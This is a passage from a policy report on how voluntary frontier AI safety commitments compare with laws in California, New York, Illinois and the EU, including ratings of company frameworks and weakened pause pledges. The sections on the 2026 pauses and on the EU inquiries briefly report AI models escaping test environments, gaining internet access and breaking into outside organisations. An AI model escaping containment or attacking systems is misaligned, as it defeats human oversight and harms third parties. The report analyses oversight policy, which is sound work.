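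About a month after the deadline, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed published frameworks from ten of the 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The list gave no publication dates, so some of the ten may have missed the deadline, and xAI's document was a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. Of the four later signatories, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, and 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

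The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test that February and found that most of the 16 had not fully kept the promise. The companies it faulted included Meta and xAI as well as Mistral, so it evidently did not consider publishing a document enough.

The total then stopped growing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted 12 frameworks that December, and it also recorded what each contained:

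| Seoul signatories, December 2025 | Number | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Had published a framework | 12 | 60% |
| Framework set thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | 45% |
| Framework had conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 45% |
| Framework had conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |
| Framework had conditions for halting both | 6 | 30% |

The last row comes from comparing METR's two lists of names. The six companies were Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every signatory had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not control, but fewer than a third had a policy that covered both development and deployment.

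The deadline probably prompted some companies to write frameworks. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered three, and by March 2025 METR listed 12. Anthropic had had a policy since September 2023, so the promise required little new from it.

Signatories have published frameworks more often than non-signatories, but with so few companies to compare, a developer's home country explains who published at least as well as its signature does. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded in July 2026, five of the seven signatories had published a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, had. Both non-signatories are Chinese, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework either.

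### How reviewers rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper was written for SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic's framework scored highest with 34%, Cohere's scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

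Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. But a company that copied the best existing practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, using only practices that at least one AI company has already put in writing. The gap is widest in governance, meaning who takes decisions and who checks them, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, which does not depend on any unsolved problem in AI.

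Much of the problem is vague wording. Companies write that they "may consider" a measure or will act "as appropriate", even for steps as serious as pausing development. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Such a framework may be useful to the engineers who work with it, but outsiders cannot use it to predict what the company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept its promises. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company's conduct could be better or worse than its framework suggests.

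The Future of Life Institute's index also tries to assess conduct. Seven experts graded companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and survey answers from the five companies that replied. Scores run from 0 to 4.3, as in American university grades. The table compares them with scores from a year earlier, published in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework grade, July 2026 |
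|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

The reviewers mostly complained about who has the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a release independently of senior executives. xAI had thresholds but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about whether to release the model. Almost no company got a truly independent review of its safety tests, and developers paid some of the outside testers.

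The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that its panel includes prominent people who share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company's staff or leaders endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy rather than product safety. The reviewers also had to assume that the companies' reports were truthful. Still, SaferAI ranked the same company first using a different method, and both groups found the same weaknesses in thresholds and oversight.

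Six of the seven companies graded in both years improved their overall scores, most of them slightly. The institute added indicators over that period, so a difference of a few hundredths is not meaningful. Laws in California and the European Union that now require frameworks may also account for some of the improvement in them.

### Late and missing reports

The companies' sixth promise to the White House was to report on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without such a report, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model.

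OpenAI's reply may well have been correct under the 2023 wording, which covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. Google's reply is weaker because the public could use the model, whatever Google called it. Each company relied on its own classification of its product, and nobody else was responsible for deciding whether a report was due.

Mistral, which signed in Seoul, had still not published a framework in July 2026. After its failing grade that month, it told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. Mistral publishes its weights, so businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need, and it said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is also a risk. That is a respectable argument about who should control AI, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published framework. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing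 them, so it is more important to decide beforehand what would be too dangerous to publish.

A company can also test a model late without breaking a promise. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The companies had promised the White House that they would test models before public release, not before internal use. In 2023, few people were thinking about the risks of a model that only its developer's staff could use. According to the same survey, OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

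### Rewriting the promise to stop

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. This commitment applied regardless of what its rivals did. By June 2026 Anthropic had adopted version 3.0, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, replaced the commitment with "consideration" of a pause, dependent on what competitors were doing. One reviewer judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

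OpenAI had made a similar change a year earlier. Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The second version, from April 2025, still barred the release of models with highly dangerous abilities until OpenAI had sufficiently reduced the risks. But it added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do this only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, satisfied itself that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

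The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. As of December 2025, six companies had frameworks that covered halting both development and deployment. Four of them had therefore weakened their pledges to pause by the following July. The other two, G42 and Microsoft, were not in the index.

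A reasonable argument for these clauses is that a careful company prevents little harm by holding back a model that helps people make weapons if a reckless company has already released a similar one. The careful company also loses customers and influence to the reckless one. DNA suppliers that screen their orders had the same problem, so their consortium asked Congress for rules that would bind everyone.

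When several companies have such a clause, the least careful developer can determine how far the rest may lower their safeguards. Suppose, on an invented scale of strictness from 0 to 10, that four developers keep their safeguards at 8, and each may drop to one point above its least careful rival. If a fifth developer, which has promised nothing, releases a model with safeguards at 3, all four may drop to 4, even if they were sincere about their original policies. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the condition is met.

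None of this necessarily broke the Seoul agreement, which let companies revise their approach. But the companies also promised to explain their reasons in public, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. A company that weakened its framework without giving a reason broke one of the few Seoul promises that outsiders can check.

### The pauses of 2026

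By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute observed that the companies attached heavy conditions. A pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that others could verify, and no company offered to stop first.

Within months, both had unilaterally stopped some of their work. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Eleven days is short, but a company racing its rivals does not lightly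 stop training its best models, and OpenAI restarted with stricter controls.

Anthropic's delay was longer, and no accident prompted it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had earlier given up a Pentagon contract on principle, refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its model.

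These acts are better evidence of sincerity than any framework, because the companies gave something up. They also show that a company's promises and actions can move in opposite directions. Anthropic removed the duty to pause unilaterally from its policy, then unilaterally delayed its next model within the year. Someone who had read only the policy would have underestimated the company. But outsiders cannot count on a pause that depends on the chief executive's judgement, and the public knows about both pauses mainly from the companies themselves.

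The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate depends on the group's model of AI progress, but a small number is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors have not stopped. The delay may be more useful for the security work Anthropic does during it than for the time it adds. Training is due to begin in January 2027.

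## How AI commitments are becoming law

Anthropic could choose whether to delay its next model, but the law now requires it to follow its own safety framework. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it. SB 53 notes in its preamble that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them disclosed enough to protect the public. The European Union has comparable rules, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

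This is hardening by statute, and the wording changed considerably along the way:

| Promise | Voluntary wording | Binding wording |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Seoul, 2024: publish one, and do not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its risks stay too high | California and New York: "write, implement, comply with" and publish one |
| Incident report | White House, 2023: join a forum that can share information on "emerging risks and threats" | California: report a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York: within 72 hours |
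| Outside audit | Seoul, 2024: explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess risks | Illinois: an independent audit every year from 2028 |

SB 53 gave the framework legal force but left out the promise to stop. The law requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it reviews test results before a release. It does not forbid releasing a model that has crossed a threshold unless the developer's own framework does.

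Incident reporting changed more. In 2023 companies could choose what to share, when and with whom, but now they must report to a particular public office by a deadline. Auditing has made the slowest progress. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, which is close to the wording of the Seoul commitments.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Since August 2025, its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces several of the Act's requirements to ethics guidelines that an EU expert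 group wrote in 2019.

The Act states these duties briefly, and a code of practice explains how to fulfil them. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that decline must show this by other adequate means. Because the duties apply either way, companies have less to gain by leaving this code than platforms had by leaving the disinformation code.

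The code's chapter on safety and security keeps more of the Seoul promise than the American statutes do. A signatory decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and commits to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the risk is within that limit. It must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The first incident report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for other harms.

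Each company still sets its own limit on risk, however. It sends its full framework to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, not to the public. Mistral had published no framework by July 2026, but it could have given one to the AI Office privately. The code may therefore give regulators more information without helping anyone else judge a company.

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026, four had signed the whole code, one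 had signed part of it and four had signed none of it.

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

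### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission soon had a reason to use these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission sent its first requests to developers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break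 out of. The episode shows the value of a legal backstop, because the regulator could demand information that the companies had not volunteered.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to do so, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

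The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Act applies. The Commission's best reply is that the Act's rules on systemic risk require developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

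The reply is more convincing if the model that escaped was already on sale, or was a version of one that was, because the developer would already have had duties for it. If the exemption applies, the most detailed AI law in force will not cover a model that breaks into other companies' computers before its release. This gap matters more as developers use unreleased models more heavily.

### California, New York and Illinois

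The American statutes are narrower than the AI Act and focus on disclosure. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to "frontier developers", defined as those that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most duties fall on frontier developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

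| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten topics |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
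| Largest civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |

The table's sources are the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) for New York's duties, BillTrack50 for California's penalty, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* for New York's penalties.

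The Illinois law, SB 315, is similar but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Companies and auditors will have more than a year after the law takes effect to work out what an audit involves.

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue. A state lawsuit might still hurt the company by revealing internal documents or alarming its customers.

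The statutes close some gaps in the 2023 promises. Under those promises, each company decided for itself which models needed a safety report, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. SB 53 instead uses computing power to determine which models need a report, and the developer must publish it by the day of release. The statute exempts releases made mainly for evaluation, and a developer could argue that an early release qualifies, but that argument would be hard to defend for a product open to everyone. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use.

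The definition of a critical safety incident leaves a larger gap. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and harm from a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer may not qualify. So neither state's definition would clearly have required a report on the two incidents that prompted the EU's inquiries.

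Congress could also override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered advisers to work with Congress on a national framework that would displace conflicting state rules (Morrison Foerster, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal state statutes, so they remain in force unless Congress or a court acts.

### Breaking a framework and rewriting it

These statutes are unusual because the company writes the rule that the state then enforces. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two outside teams will test its safeguards against biological weapons before each release, then releases a model after only one test. Before 2026, the most likely legal risk was a claim that the company had deceived its customers. Now California's attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the model was dangerous or that anyone relied on the promise.

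But the developer can change the framework instead. If it reduces the requirement from two teams to one and then releases the model, it has complied. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so under the statute's wording the public might learn of the change after the release. If the framework had said only that the company "may consider" a second test, there would have been nothing to enforce.

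SB 53 permits changes like Anthropic's move from a duty to pause to a duty to consider pausing, provided the company explains them. The statute may give other companies a reason to make their wording vaguer, because a specific promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one does not. That risk cannot explain every retreat, because OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed the bill.

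SB 53 also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This may matter more than the duty to comply, because outsiders have mostly had to take companies' word, and a company now takes a legal risk if it misleads them. The state still needs a way to detect violations. California protects employees who report them and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York left out such protections, along with the outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

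### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable statute and has returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. Under its main terms, each company would adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor assess them, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

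The accord is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It asks companies to ensure their models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways", a clear response to the summer's incidents. More than 30 people sat at the president's table, but only six company leaders signed, none of them from Microsoft. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a French lawyer, Eric Barbry, asked who would punish a company that broke it.

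According to its last paragraph, "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. This is the kind of link to future law that Floridi looks for, but it lacks his timetable. The administration did set up a task force. In October, the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This demand had no basis in statute.

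*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

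These dates make it easy to check whether the companies have acted, but not how well. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, who then has no deadline for finishing the audit. The January standards are the companies' own. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible aim after the summer's break-ins, but an auditor would need a much more precise standard to test whether a company has met it.

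### Whether "voluntary" access amounts to licensing

The government's other voluntary programme, early access to new models, may be much less voluntary. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had let a Commerce Department testing centre examine models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.

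The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The administration finished a detailed access framework in August but did not publish it. In September a coalition wrote to the president asking for its release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

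The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the programme voluntary "in name only". Its writer, Adam Conner, argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did, because every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June. Conner's later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), points out that the public still does not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

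Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, observed that the June order created no mandatory licence and could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticised the order for not making testing mandatory. Both wrote before 12 June, when the government acted against Anthropic. They may have read the order correctly, but the system they described may have lasted only ten days.

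Under licensing, a company needs permission before a release and faces consequences if it goes ahead without it. Anthropic faced consequences and OpenAI waited for permission, so the programme worked like licensing for those two companies in the summer of 2026. It is less clear whether it works that way in general. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, so other companies might expect gentler treatment. Officials may also have feared Mythos in particular, which was unusually good at hacking.

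The legal basis is also doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export-control law fits poorly, partly because in May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. A company that refused the government's request might therefore win in court, but it could lose months of sales while waiting for a ruling. No published rule binds anyone, so soft law has not hardened in the strict sense. Yet this arrangement may be worse for companies than a licensing law, which would normally state its criteria and allow an appeal.

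The James Madison Institute had argued against writing pre-release review into law, saying any such choke point would become "a tool of political power". The danger is real, but a government can create a choke point without a statute, as the events of June showed. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, subject to disclosure and court review.

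### The Paris Call

International promises remain softer than the state laws or the AI Act. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

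The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both this document and the White House accord. Google and Meta had joined the White House accord, while Microsoft had stayed out of it, so a company's refusal to sign one document is weak evidence of its attitude to promises in general.

Germany and Canada were among more than 20 countries that in September urged governments to make testing compulsory for the most advanced models and to have independent reviewers examine them. The United States, Britain, China, Russia and France, where most of the leading developers are based, did not join them. France then led the Paris Call, which was less demanding.

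### Competition law

Companies that want to hold each other to a promise face a legal obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

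American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and public statements by several executives that the industry should slow down are weak evidence of one. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly lobby the government for a law restraining them all, even when the law would reduce competition.

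The antitrust risk is much greater if companies enforce a standard themselves. Suppose five developers agreed to release no model until a common auditor had approved it, and to stop supplying computing power to any member that broke the agreement. They would be limiting what they sell and agreeing to punish a competitor. Arguing that the agreement was for safety might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A shared testing method that each company is free to use carries far less risk.

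Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The White House accord largely avoids the antitrust problem because each company hires its own auditor and sets its own standards, but this also means that no signatory can discipline another. A statute would work better because companies can obey the same law without conspiring with each other.

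### Whether the laws came too early

One objection to all these statutes is that they make poor practice the legal standard. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the published frameworks low scores, yet SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which lets the industry influence what the law expects of it. Once a company can say it complies, it has less reason to do more, and legislators may turn to other problems.

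New York's experience supports this worry, because California's weaker statute became the model for New York's before anyone knew how well it worked. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had a law. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, and signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed the audit requirement.

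Illinois provides evidence to the contrary, because within months it passed a similar law that restored the audits. New York's new office can also write regulations, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report with any recommended changes to the law. Waiting doesn't guarantee that legislatures will have better practices to copy, since several leading developers weakened their promises to pause while those promises were still largely voluntary.

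The statutes also let companies decide what their frameworks contain, so the content can improve or deteriorate without any change in the law. They do fix the size of the penalties, the definition of an incident and the training threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The threshold may become outdated fastest, because more efficient training will let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. California will not require a framework from a developer whose models fall below the threshold.

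## Which design features went with success, and which of them AI commitments have

Most research that compares many voluntary programmes is about pollution, because factories and power stations produce figures that economists can analyse. The OECD's 2003 review, *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, found that the environmental effectiveness of such programmes was "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". Coglianese and Nash report that in most of the cases it covered, something other than the programme had probably caused any improvement. Later OECD guidance suggests this is because companies know better than governments how far their pollution will fall without a programme, so they can agree to targets they would have met anyway.

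Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, compared seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the institute's magazine, Resources (2007), they put the effects at between zero and 28%. The 28% figure is for 33/50, whose effect economists still dispute. The other six programmes dealt with energy or greenhouse gases, and their effects were all below 10%, typically about 5%.

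Strong incentives brought firms into programmes without making each of them do much more. Denmark refunded nearly all of a carbon tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an efficiency agreement, and firms that broke the agreement had to repay the whole refund. Participants still saved only 2% to 8%, and the study behind the upper figure covered few firms. Britain combined its agreements with an energy tax and enrolled about 12,000 sites, nearly all that were eligible, but the effects were again modest. Wide participation is still valuable, because if members cut their emissions by 5%, a programme that covers all emissions cuts the total by 5%, while one that covers a tenth of them cuts it by 0.5%.

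In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer later put the likely limit at about 5% and warned that some early gains had faded. They saw a use for voluntary programmes where a mandate was premature or would take years, but found them hard to defend where the public wanted dramatic changes in behaviour.

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of George Mason University combined nine earlier studies of more than 30,000 firms. Non-participants performed 7.7% better than participants, and 24% better than participants in programmes where firms monitored themselves, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade-press report on their work. These figures don't prove that joining made firms worse, because dirtier firms are often keener to join. But the difference between the two figures suggests that programmes with outside certification did better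 than those without.

Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, also found, from 103 studies of 23 programmes, that members improved their environmental performance more where a programme had rigorous rules. But rigorous programmes may also attract more committed firms, and Responsible Care's outside auditors made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents.

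The largest review by number of programmes is the RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015). The RSPB is a British bird conservation charity that campaigns for environmental regulation, so it was not a neutral judge. It scored 161 schemes on whether they met their targets, how ambitious those targets were and how many firms took part. Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1, and one of its overall measures multiplied them:

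impact = target achievement × target ambition × uptake

A scheme achieves little if hardly anyone joins, even if its targets are ambitious and every member meets them. The RSPB found that 82% of the schemes did poorly on at least one measure. Among schemes that worked alongside other policies or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% scored medium or high on every measure available, compared with 8% of the rest. The direction of this difference is more reliable than its size, because the second group included schemes for which the RSPB had no information about threats, and the charity could score fewer than a fifth of all schemes on all three measures.

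Several of these reviews draw on the same programmes, such as 33/50 and Responsible Care, so they are not independent. Still, reviewers with different methods and sympathies agree that the average effect is small and that outside checks and the threat of law tend to go with better results.

### The database of AI programmes

Researchers have nothing comparable for AI. The Arizona State University database of 634 AI programmes records what the programmes' texts contain, not what anyone did about them. About 30% of the programmes publicly mention some way of enforcing or implementing them, according to *How soft law is used in AI governance*, a Brookings article by two of the database's creators, Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez.

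The 30% figure overstates enforcement because the category includes staff training, internal committees and internal "champions" who promote the programme, as well as outside verification. The first three would not necessarily reveal a broken promise. Only 16 of the 634 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes. The database also stops at the end of 2019, before the frontier AI commitments, so it describes the earlier practices that carried over into them. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that organisations will "certainly" abandon a programme if enforcing it is not in their interest.

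### What its supporters learned from older technologies

Marchant and Gutierrez also worked on a set of historical studies. Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas (2020), in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance*, drew together cases from environmental technology, nanotechnology, information technology and the life sciences. Gutierrez summarised their main finding in an interview with the Carnegie Council. Successful programmes gave organisations at least one of these reasons to comply:

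- The government had set out what it expected, and a law would follow if they ignored it.
- They could keep the government out by acting first.
- Complying helped them directly, for example by improving their reputation or protecting them from lawsuits.

In the same interview, Marchant called the record "really mixed", with some successes and many failures. The Charles Koch Foundation funded the project, which ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021) describes as a study of alternatives to the kind of regulation that can hinder innovation. Scholars studying such alternatives had little reason to exaggerate soft law's failures.

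The list is less helpful for predicting success, because failed programmes offered some of the same incentives. Publishing a self-driving safety report could help a company's reputation, but most companies did not publish one. An incentive has to outweigh the burden of complying. Marchant and Gutierrez's remedy, *Soft law 2.0*, is to build incentives and ways of demonstrating compliance into a programme from the start. They say finding the best combination will take more experiments.

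*Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (Thierer, 2020), which covers internet domain names, online content, privacy and cybersecurity, takes a more favourable view. Adam Thierer was then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours light regulation. Like Marchant, he compares soft law with the likely alternative, which he thinks is often no governance at all.

Thierer's best evidence is a contrast between two rating systems. The one for video games succeeded, while one for labelling web content failed. There were far fewer games than web pages, and Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo agreed to enforce the game ratings on their consoles. No company had such control over the web. He calls it ironic that decentralised governance may need a few powerful organisations to work.

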